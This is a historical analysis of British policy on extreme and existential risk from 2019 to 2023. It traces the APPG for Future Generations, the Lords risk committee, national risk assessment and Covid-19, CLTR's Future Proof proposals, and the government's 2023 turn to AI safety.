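By March 2019 the group had 23 members. It held an event about every three months, and few parliamentarians came. Grants then allowed it to employ two people. Sam Hilton, who had worked in the civil service and in effective altruism, worked four days a week, and Caroline Baylon, a specialist in defence and foresight, worked one. The first impact report of the APPG for Future Generations put the cost of the next fifteen months at about £38,000. By April 2020 the group had 75 members.

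*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) covers the thirteen months from June 2020. The secretariat spent about £63,500 and had the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Its money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists use to pool donations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Membership reached 108, including 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbenchers, but joining did not commit anyone to much. Median attendance at events in 2021 was 13 parliamentarians, and the staff considered seven MPs highly engaged.

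The staff aimed to meet 80% of their targets and judged that they had met 59%. One target was to quadruple use of the phrase "future generations" in Parliament from its 2013 level, and use rose to 3.6 times that level. Since the staff drafted speeches for MPs and campaigned for a bill with the phrase in its title, the figure partly measures their own activity.

### The Lords committee on extreme risks

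The first change the group claimed credit for involved a temporary select committee. Each year the House of Lords chooses subjects for special inquiries lasting about twelve months, and in 2020 Rees proposed one on risk assessment and risk planning. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) records that the peers considering the proposals shortlisted his on 17 June.

Rees made his case on 13 July, in a hearing transcribed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He called Covid-19 a "wake-up call" and reminded his colleagues that the National Risk Register had put deaths from a new virus at no more than 100. He then reasoned as an insurer would, multiplying the probability of a disaster by its cost to work out what protection is worth. For instance, a 1% annual chance of a £500 billion disaster would justify spending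 up to £5 billion a year to remove the risk. Rees thought the right sum was in the billions or tens of billions and called current spending "peanuts in comparison". The weak point of this method is that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened.

Earl Howe, the government's deputy leader in the Lords, wanted the inquiry to avoid Covid-19 altogether because so many others were studying it. Rees agreed. The pandemic therefore helped Rees get a committee focused mainly on the other disasters for which Britain might be unprepared. The House appointed it in October 2020.

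Three of the committee's twelve members declared ties to CSER: Rees, and Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, who were visiting researchers there. Another member, Lord Clement-Jones, had chaired the 2018 inquiry into AI. The committee heard 85 witnesses, including researchers from FHI and CSER, an adviser to the Singaporean centre that the Cambridge students had studied, and three novelists.

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The report defined an extreme risk as an event that causes widespread damage to society and compromises the government's strategic objectives. That definition covers catastrophic as well as existential risks, and the case studies included climate change and a Derbyshire reservoir that nearly flooded a town in 2019. Existential-risk researchers had helped bring about the inquiry and gave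 evidence to it, but the report was mostly about national resilience.

The committee found that official risk planning was too secretive and centralised, and gave too little weight to unlikely events with very serious consequences. Its main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, separate from the ministries and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would audit each department's plans. It also wanted a spending target for resilience, and risk assessments that looked five years ahead instead of two, or fifteen years for slow-moving or unlikely dangers. Every two years the public would receive a booklet on preparing for emergencies, modelled on a Swedish one. Both Houses would debate the national risk assessment annually, and a new joint committee would scrutinise the government's planning.

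Ministers replied on 17 March 2022. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) opens by saying that the government "agrees with the spirit" of the report, which commits it to very little. The committee could not press for more, because special inquiry committees close when they report. Peers debated the report on 12 January 2023, thirteen months after its publication (House of Lords, 2023). The committee's chair, the Conservative Lord Arbuthnot, contrasted the official estimate of 100 deaths with the roughly 211,000 that had occurred.

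Hilton, writing on a forum as weeatquince (2025), later reviewed the results in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. Risk assessment had noticeably improved, with more detail and a five-year view of some risks. The government had appointed a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, but without statutory powers or oversight of risk management. Hilton found no public change to the rules on spending. Ministers had been more willing to improve their documents than to accept an independent auditor or commit money.

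### The Future Generations Bill

A House of Lords Library summary, which a reader quoted beneath Brian and Hilton's report, describes Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, a private member's bill. The bill would have legally required ministers to publish national wellbeing goals and report on progress towards them. Any proposed change to public spending, taxation or policy would have needed an assessment of its effect on future generations. The bill would also have created a commissioner for the whole of the United Kingdom and a joint committee of Parliament, much like the one the Cambridge students had recommended for a later stage.

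Labour and the Greens both promised a Future Generations Bill in their manifestos for the December 2019 election. The group's staff said the parties did so independently of it. The Conservatives won, and in March 2020 the government said it could not support Bird's bill "as it stands". The secretariat then helped redraft the bill to appeal to Conservatives, and in June 2021 Simon Fell, a Conservative MP and a vice-chair of the group, introduced a version in the Commons.

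The campaign had plenty of goodwill. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties took part in short online meetings with its young supporters. Bird's redrafted bill came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills, and by the staff's count only three peers spoke against it in debate. It had reached committee stage by October 2021 but did not become law. Members of the group wrote to the attorney general, whose office replied that existing mechanisms were sufficient.

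This does not fit the party explanation well, because MPs and peers from every large party were sympathetic to the idea, yet the governing party declined to legislate. An MP risks almost nothing by supporting a principle, whereas ministers would have had to justify each budget to a commissioner. Brian and Hilton themselves concluded that the group should focus less on the full bill and look for smaller changes.

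The bill's connection to existential risk was also fairly loose. The Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse told the Commons in May 2021 that it would require a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead, and mentioned nuclear proliferation, future technologies and pandemics. The secretariat had drafted some of her words. But the Library's summary lists goals, indicators, company reports and purchasing rules, and does not include the kind of specific duty concerning extinction or dangerous technology that the students had asked for.

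In Scotland, the secretariat helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, draft a resolution for a future generations law, which her party's conference passed in November 2020. The SNP put the policy in its manifesto but called the planned law the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill. The staff attributed the name largely to other campaigners' preference for that language. By December 2025 Scotland still had no commissioner.

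### How much credit the group deserves

The group's supporters have described its part in setting up the Lords committee differently. The first impact report said the group, "working with Lord Rees" and sixteen other members, had led the House to agree to the inquiry. The abstract of *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton 2021) said the group "pushed" Parliament to set it up. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, said more modestly that the group had supported Rees in calling for it.

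Parliament's records fit the modest version best. The House of Lords (2020) record for 29 July lists Rees as the proposer. At the hearing he said that 21 peers had expressed interest, and he did not mention the APPG. The group may still have helped, because politicians seldom thank the people who gather their signatures. If the sixteen members were among the 21 peers, most of his declared support came from the group's list.

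The staff's dates are less reliable. Hilton wrote in a retrospective that the Lords confirmed the committee in April 2020, but according to the House of Lords (2021), the Liaison Committee recommended pausing special inquiries that month because of Covid-19. It recommended Rees's proposal in July.

Rees, a Cambridge researcher, had been warning about catastrophes since 2003 and could have made his proposal without the group's paid staff. The inquiry is therefore good evidence of his influence in Parliament but weaker evidence of what the staff achieved. The inquiry also depended on Covid-19, which persuaded peers that the subject was urgent.

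Hilton and Baylon had a better claim to have influenced officials. They wrote a paper on Britain's risk management, based partly on interviews with twelve current and former civil servants, according to the APPG for Future Generations. Cabinet Office staff emailed the pair in November 2020 to say they would review the method of the national risk assessment. The group launched the paper in February 2021, and in March the government promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. Brian and Hilton report that the deputy national security adviser then sent Hilton a letter saying that the work had contributed to the review. The letter is stronger evidence of influence than press coverage or event attendance, because a senior official had no need to flatter a small charity-funded group.

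Brian and Hilton claimed 85% of the credit for the promised review and estimated a 67% chance that it would not have happened without them. According to the retrospective, the 85% is their share of the work done by outside organisations, so it leaves out anything that officials did themselves. Brian and Hilton also admitted that their easy success might mean they had proposed what the government was already planning. If so, the episode supports the civil-service explanation at least as well as the university one.

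In 2025 Hilton cut the 85% to 50%, because other organisations, including CLTR, had done much to get the government to act. Hilton also cut the estimate of the group's share of the credit for Scotland's plans from 95% to 45%. Hilton deserves some praise for publishing these revisions, as few advocacy groups would.

They also undermine the most striking figure in the 2021 report, that the group could achieve "a major policy success for each £35,000". That calculation counted three successes: the Lords committee, the promised review and the Scottish commitment. Rees might have obtained the Lords committee anyway, and Scotland had not kept its commitment four years later. Founders Pledge repeated the claims to prospective donors but offered no independent evidence that the group had caused the changes.

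### Whether donors bought access

A critic could point out that donors with an unusual view of the future paid for staff who wrote speaking notes and newspaper articles for MPs, redrafted a bill and spoke to a minister's office before a debate. One of the group's targets was to have five members willing to submit parliamentary questions "for us". The group planned to produce policy changes through parliamentarians, which most people would call lobbying, though Brian and Hilton insisted that it was not a lobby group. Jones and colleagues had openly described APPGs from the start as a channel through which charities, campaigners and even businesses could lobby, and had suggested that CSER or FHI might support the new group.

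The usual reply is that an APPG has no powers and must declare its outside funding. The group also published its budget and named its donors, who stood to gain no contract or tax break. By June 2022 it had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. These are small sums for several years' work in a national parliament.

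Declaring the money answers only part of the objection. Someone reading Hobhouse's speech in the official record would not learn who had drafted it, and a group working on, say, poverty in old age may have no donor willing to pay for the same service. But the group's later history suggests that the donors had little control over what they were paying for. When Baylon took over in 2022, the group's work moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton thought that effective altruist funders might for a while have been paying for work that did not match their interests. The choice of subjects depended heavily on one or two employees, though they said they followed the members' interests.

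### After 2021

The group was also fragile because it depended on so few people. Hilton cut back to one day a week in early 2021 after failing to raise enough money, and Natasha Brian, the only full-time employee, resigned in March 2022. The group's inquiry into long-term policymaking heard from former ministers, former heads of the civil service and a Nobel laureate in economics, but nobody finished the report. In June 2023, as ministers turned their attention to AI, the group published scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. It listed research on large language models among the things it would do with more money.

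Baylon had to stop work in early 2024 because of a family emergency, and there was no money for a replacement. Without a secretariat, the group lost its registration that March, so it did not exist when Labour took office in July. It registered again and resumed its events in November 2025.

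## Risk planning, Covid-19 and new advisers in Whitehall, 2010 to early 2023

When Cabinet Office staff promised Hilton and Baylon a review in November 2020, the department's Civil Contingencies Secretariat had been drawing up a classified list of emergencies that could strike the country, and scoring each one, since 2005. If Britain took existential risk seriously because its officials were used to planning for catastrophe, there should be evidence of this in the list and the plans based on it.

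### How officials score a disaster

Until 2019 the secretariat kept one list of domestic emergencies over the next five years and another of wider threats to national security over the next twenty, according to Hallett (2024), *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public Covid-19 inquiry she chaired. Officials then merged the lists into a single National Security Risk Assessment. The government has published the public version, the National Risk Register, since 2008.

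The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* says that each risk belongs to a department, which consults scientists and other experts inside and outside government. The department then writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The guidance explains that if departments could choose any scenario, the Cabinet Office might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

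Officials discard the most extreme possibilities before they settle on a scenario. In a pre-pandemic edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, they explained that they chose the worst case after "highly implausible scenarios are excluded". They were still doing this in 2025, when the government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* left out "extreme or implausible variations" of each health risk.

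The scenario then gets two scores from one to five, which fix its place on a grid. The likelihood score depends on the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the period under review. The impact score combines seven broad kinds of harm. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* gives these levels:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
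| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The chance of a disaster depends heavily on the length of the period assessed. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance within two years and a 63% chance within a century. Older editions of the register covered the next five years. By 2021 the public register covered only the next two, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* reports that the government later returned to five years, but only for non-malicious risks, such as a natural pandemic.

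### Pandemic influenza, from scenario to plan

Pandemic influenza was the government's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a senior official, Clara Swinson, briefed him on it in a note that Hallett quotes. Swinson put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and estimated 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case.

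The estimate of deaths rests on two assumptions in the government's 2011 influenza strategy, that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 67 million, 33.5 million people would have symptoms and up to 837,500 would die. An annual chance of 3% comes to about 14% over five years. On the present grid, influenza would therefore score four for likelihood and five for impact, the same scores that officials give to future pandemics in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

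However, Swinson's rate of three pandemics a century covers pandemics of any size. The worst of them, from 1918 to 1920, killed about 228,000 people in Britain, and the one that began in 1957 killed about 5,000. Even allowing for today's larger population, the chance of a pandemic that kills 750,000 should be below 3% a year.

The strategy was based on this scenario and aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It assumed that nobody could keep a new virus out of the country and that local measures would do little to slow it. Healthy people were to carry on as normal for as long as possible. The strategy relied on voluntary compliance with official advice and included no plan for a lockdown.

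This method gives little weight to rarer and worse events. In January 2021 Toby Ord, the FHI philosopher, sent written evidence to the Lords committee on risk planning. His *Three lines of defence* put the chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 30. If that risk were the same every year, it would be 0.17% over five years, which falls in the lowest band.

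Such an event would probably never reach the grid, because officials would set it aside as implausible and write a scenario about a smaller outbreak, which would be more likely and easier to plan for. If it were scored, it could get no more than five for impact, and the 2026 guide also rates a national power cut as catastrophic. The grid cannot show that people would recover from a power cut but not from extinction.

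Officials had a reasonable defence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to prepare for several pandemic scenarios. They aimed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible for resilience for much of the decade, still thought it was a mistake to emphasise likelihood, because some very unlikely events would have huge effects. The Royal Academy of Engineering also told the government in 2021 that decisions should be based on impact and preparedness, since likelihood was often too hard to estimate.

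### What Covid-19 revealed

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for "the wrong pandemic".

The classified assessments did contain a second disease scenario, for new infections other than influenza, which assumed 200 deaths in both 2014 and 2019. The health department had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. The government's expert advisers had described an outbreak on that scale as likely, but warned in 2013 that "beyond that no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible. Planners needed a number, so they used the one based on SARS. Covid-19 spread far more easily than SARS and had killed over 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, according to official figures.

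The assessments also referred repeatedly to a national contingency plan for SARS that would be a basis for dealing with similar diseases. Hallett asked the government for this plan and received only interim documents from two health agencies. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Officials had described the influenza strategy as adaptable to other diseases, but the government virtually abandoned it once Covid-19 arrived.

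Hancock told the inquiry that planning for the consequences of a pandemic without planning to stop it was a larger error than preparing for influenza. He had been health secretary for eighteen months before Covid-19 reached Britain and had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "half" agreed. Whitty thought it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else had failed.

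Some people inside government had seen the problem years before. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser who later published Ord and Beckstead's paper on existential risk, wrote to David Cameron that departments did not consistently use the risk assessment to decide how to prevent disasters. He raised it twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment said that paying attention to prevention was "admirable" but did not want it to reduce the document's "agility". In July 2019, five months before Covid-19 appeared, Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that the method did not capture how one emergency could set off others. She agreed that this was worth exploring.

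Two of Hallett's expert witnesses said that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But one of them also called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020, and Hallett held that officials could and should have assessed the risk. She also blamed ministers for not challenging the advice they received.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that British officials were already good at dealing with extreme risk. Even a natural pandemic, the kind of catastrophe they had studied most, exposed gaps that their own scientific advisers had pointed out. A more modest version of the civil-service explanation still holds. Britain had officials whose job was to think about disasters and a document that they regularly revised, so anyone with a proposal knew where to send it. After 2020, the gaps exposed by the pandemic gave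 those officials an embarrassing reason to revise the document.

### Ord's evidence and *Future Proof*

Ord took his risk estimates from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He described them as rough personal estimates and noted that other experts would differ.

| Cause of an existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human interests | 1 in 10 |
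| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids or comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the combined risk falls below 9%, which a sceptic about AI might still find alarmingly high. Ord also rated engineered pandemics as over 300 times more dangerous to humanity's future than natural ones. Covid-19 had made ministers willing to listen, but he wanted them to worry mainly about other threats. He argued that if they prepared only for another coronavirus, they would repeat the mistake they had made with influenza.

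He proposed borrowing the "three lines of defence" that large firms often use against risk. In the first line, eight small units inside departments would manage particular dangers from day to day. A unit of three officials would cover AI, at about £260,000 a year, and a unit of six would cover biological threats. The second line would be a deputy national security adviser with an office of eleven, who would hold the departments to account. The third would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute that audited everyone else.

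Ord estimated that all this would cost £8.26 million a year, including about £4 million for first projects. A minister could approve a budget that small without much argument, whereas Rees had told the Lords a few months earlier that the right level of spending was in the billions. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. About twenty experts had said they would like to lead or work in the new bodies. Their willingness made the plan easier to carry out, but it also meant that researchers on extreme risk were asking the state to create jobs for people like themselves.

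Five months later CLTR turned the evidence into a longer report for ministers, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). All three were well placed to write it. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office, Sophie Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, and Ord had advised both the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. Contributors to the report included Hilton, several researchers from FHI and CSER, and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board.

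They made little use of philosophy. They called their plan an insurance policy and compared the cost of better preparation with the £300 billion or more that Covid-19 had cost in 2020. They defined extreme risks to include disasters that kill a tenth of humanity as well as those that end it. The Conservative Letwin, the Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse and the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne endorsed the report.

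The biosecurity chapter recommended making one body responsible for the full range of biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It also proposed a £3 million prize for software that could help identify unknown pathogens. A laboratory would sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compare it with a database. In early 2020 such a test would have shown a virus similar to SARS but distinct from it. The chapter also proposed requiring companies that make DNA to order to check each order against known dangerous pathogens, so that nobody could buy the parts of one by post.

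On AI, Ord and colleagues proposed £600,000 a year to track technical progress and £35 million a year to provide free computing power to safety researchers and others working for public benefit. They wanted Britain to commit to keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. They also criticised the Ministry of Defence for defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that no system under development could qualify. They praised the government for setting up several bodies on AI, but thought it paid far more attention to bias and transparency than to the other dangers that worried safety researchers.

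### What the government took up

The government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published in March 2021, promised a national resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events" and mentioned an outside review of the risk assessment. Neither could have been a response to *Future Proof*, which came out three months later. Ord's evidence had reached the Lords only seven weeks before the Integrated Review, and the secretariat had commissioned the outside review from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues welcomed both commitments, but they were disappointed that the Integrated Review barely mentioned laboratory accidents and biological weapons, and found it "surprisingly light on AI".

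Ministers then consulted the public through the *Resilience Strategy Call for Evidence*. They published a Resilience Framework in December 2022 and a Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. The main proposals fared as follows.

| Proposal by Ord or CLTR | What followed | Result | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take better account of uncertain and unlikely risks in the national assessment | More general disease scenarios in 2022, and a longer horizon for risks without malice | Partly adopted | Mainly to the Royal Academy of Engineering |
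| A chief risk officer to hold ministers to account | A head of resilience without statutory powers | Partly adopted | None known |
| An independent institute to audit government plans | No such body by July 2024, when Hallett recommended a similar one | Ignored | None |
| A permanent team to test plans by attacking them | Hallett was still asking for regular use of such teams in 2024 | Ignored | None |
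| One body responsible for all biological threats | A strategy for all of them, with duties still divided between departments | Partly adopted | None known |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | The 2023 strategy announced one under that name | Adopted | None known beyond the name |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance in 2024 | Partly adopted | None known |
| Treasury rules that give more weight to the distant future | No public change by 2025 | Ignored | None |
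| Official capacity to track AI progress | AISI, from 2023 | Adopted after ChatGPT | None known for this proposal |

The pattern resembles the government's answer to the Lords committee, with better documents and a new advisory council but no independent auditor. In the Resilience Framework, the government also promised to look for a new way to assess long-term risks. A year later, according to Hallett, it reported that it had established one and would give more detail in 2024.

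The changes to the risk assessment have the best-documented origin, which is the engineers' review. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* credits this review, which a Sheffield researcher led for the Academy, with feeding into the new assessment and register. CIR Magazine's *Engineering techniques can help risk owners build organisational resilience* reports that it also fed into the Resilience Framework. Hallett independently confirms that the government took parts of the review into account, which is useful evidence because universities like to claim this kind of influence.

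Like Hilton and Ord, the engineers broadly wanted several scenarios for each risk and less reliance on likelihood, but they did not need a theory of existential risk to argue for this. The deputy national security adviser's letter to Hilton shows that the Cambridge researchers also contributed. But officials had sought outside criticism after a public failure, and they would probably have changed the assessment in much the same way without anyone from Oxford or Cambridge.

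The Biosecurity Leadership Council looks like a clearer success for CLTR because it has the same name as the council Ord and colleagues proposed. But they had modelled their proposal on an existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, so officials could have arrived at the name independently. The case for university influence is strongest for engineered pandemics and laboratory leaks, which CLTR had complained were missing from the Integrated Review and which the 2023 strategy covered.

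### Special advisers and permanent officials

A different group brought AI to Number 10's attention. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, advertised on his personal blog for mathematicians, data scientists and "weirdos" to work in Downing Street. The Spectator reprinted the advertisement as *Dominic Cummings*. Cummings praised many officials but saw "profound problems at the core of how the British state makes decisions". The Week's *Weirdos wanted* noted that applicants were to write to a Gmail address, which bypassed the usual channels for hiring civil servants. Liz Farrell, an official, replied in *Assorted Weirdos* that many civil servants would recognise the failings he had described in an earlier post, including failed projects and old-fashioned thinking.

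James Phillips was among those who joined. The Spectator describes him as a former special adviser to the prime minister for science and technology, so he was not a permanent official. In October 2023 he recalled in the magazine's *Mind games* that his team at Number 10 often spoke to AI researchers at technology companies, who thought they were much closer to superintelligence than the public discussion suggested. Some of the researchers were frightened because their systems did things they could neither predict nor understand, and his team grew increasingly concerned.

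Phillips's account is a recollection, published a week before the Bletchley summit, when claiming foresight had become attractive. If he is right, people in Downing Street were worried about advanced AI before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT alone changed minds. His account does not fit the university explanation especially well, since the warnings he describes came from inside the companies. It could support the lobbying explanation, but frightened employees speaking privately may have wanted something quite different from what their employers wanted.

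Special advisers' access lasts only as long as their jobs. Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, less than a year after his advertisement. Phillips also left government, but he continued to press the same cause as a lead author of a report on AI for former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague.

CLTR hoped to solve this problem by placing specialists among permanent officials. Ord and colleagues proposed a £1.5 million scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that lends technologists to legislators. It would have put AI experts in Parliament and the civil service, and created technical posts in ministries such as defence and business. The government already had a few such schemes, including an innovation fellowship at Number 10, but Ord and colleagues still described technical expertise on AI in government as "sorely lacking".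 Mercer, Dannreuther and Hilton moved in the other direction, out of government. A former official knows which team is writing a strategy and when it needs ideas, and that knowledge may have been more useful to CLTR than any Oxford connection.

### AI policy before ChatGPT

Johnson joked about "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in September 2019, when Cummings was his chief adviser but before the recruitment drive. In the same speech he called Britain "a global leader in ethical and responsible technology". The speech led to no immediate policy.

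The National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", went slightly further. Its discussion of regulation was mostly about bias, transparency and jobs, but Ritchie and colleagues point to a section near the end that proposed future work on catastrophic risks. In that section, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with broadly human abilities whose goals conflict with ours.

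It was remarkable for a government to publish this more than a year before ChatGPT. Three months before the strategy was published, CLTR had asked ministers to include extreme risks in it, and Phillips's team had been hearing from worried researchers. Either or both could have led to the passage, but no public document shows who proposed it. The passage committed the government to very little. The strategy kept the existing policy of leaving AI to each industry's regulators, and promised only to consider whether broader rules were needed.

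In a July 2022 policy paper on regulating AI, ministers told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and to regulate the use of AI instead of the technology itself. A regulator following those instructions would have had no reason to examine a powerful model before anyone used it, and would probably have classed the risk of losing control of AI as hypothetical.

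The risk registers were even slower to take up AI. If disaster planning had been the source of British concern about AI, AI should have appeared in the registers before politicians talked about it. In August 2023, four years after Johnson's speech, the UK government's *Foreword* (2023) to a new edition listed AI among the technologies that bring both opportunities and risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) classed AI as a chronic risk, a category for slow-moving problems that officials do not score on the grid.

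## The government changes course on AI, March to November 2023

Ministers changed course on AI in less than three months, from the end of March to the middle of June 2023. Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and put an investor who wanted to slow the technology down in charge of a £100 million taskforce. Officials followed in August, when they classed AI as a chronic risk.

### A few words in March

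On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a formal statement of its plans, titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It largely kept the policy of July 2022. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to the use of AI in their own industries. The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected to later give regulators a duty to consider them, but planned no duty for the companies that build the models.

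Existential risk is mentioned briefly in a box about a proposed central team, which would monitor dangers that fell between regulators. The team would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, and ministers gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence as an example. They also wrote there that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". The National AI Strategy of 2021 had included a similar passage, so the idea had remained in official documents through two changes of prime minister but had led to little.

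Ministers accepted that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, could transform the economy, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action", in words that Ritchie and colleagues quote. Officials spend many months preparing a white paper, so some of the text probably reflects what they thought in 2022, but ministers approved it in March, when ChatGPT had been public for four months.

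### From the pause letter to Downing Street

A week earlier, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. The signatories included Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ian Hogarth, a London technology investor. They also wanted governments to create AI regulators with powers to certify systems, and to set rules on who pays for harm caused by AI.

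The Conservative MP Damian Collins soon cited the letter in Parliament, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had set superintelligence aside in 2018, called the white paper "toothless exhortation" and complained of "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

The government's first new step was mainly about industry. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI. Ministers also hoped to make Britain "a global standard bearer" for AI safety, but that was not the main purpose of the money, which they had found before they changed course.

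At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, the British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about its dangers. He said he had some regrets about his life's work. On 13 May, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported an interview Russell had given to *The Times*. Russell said ministers were keeping to a light-touch approach even though civil servants had warned them that AI could create an existential threat.

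If that is right, permanent officials raised the danger before the company heads came to Downing Street, which supports the civil-service explanation. Russell had advised Downing Street and may well have known. But the evidence is second-hand, and no published memo confirms it.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a joint statement that the UK government published the same day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives also agreed to work with the taskforce.

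TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two people who knew about it. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. But the declaration was not published until 30 May, after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or *TIME*'s sources may have combined two conversations. The joint statement is better evidence that the subject came up, because the government published it on the day of the meeting.

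Accounts also differ on whose idea the summit was. According to TIME, Sunak invited the three men to a summit that Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three argued Britain could lead one. In the second account, the companies played a larger part in what followed, though the Lords committee had recommended a summit on different subjects five years earlier.

The declaration was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of all three companies signed it. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" by the time Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington.

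On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He added that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. Six days later the government named Hogarth chair of the taskforce and made safety its main work.

### The people around the prime minister

Ministers knew Hogarth's views when they hired him because he had published them. In his 2018 essay "AI nationalism", he asked whether the government should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind. He also predicted an arms race between countries, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies. In spring 2023 he signed the pause letter and wrote of the race to build advanced AI that "we are not powerless to slow down". These sources do not show when he first spoke to Sunak.

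Matt Clifford, the other important outsider, ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology businesses and invests in them. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that Cummings had championed in Downing Street. By early June Clifford was advising the government on the taskforce, and from late August he prepared the summit as one of the prime minister's two representatives. The other, Jonathan Black, was a civil servant on leave at Oxford.

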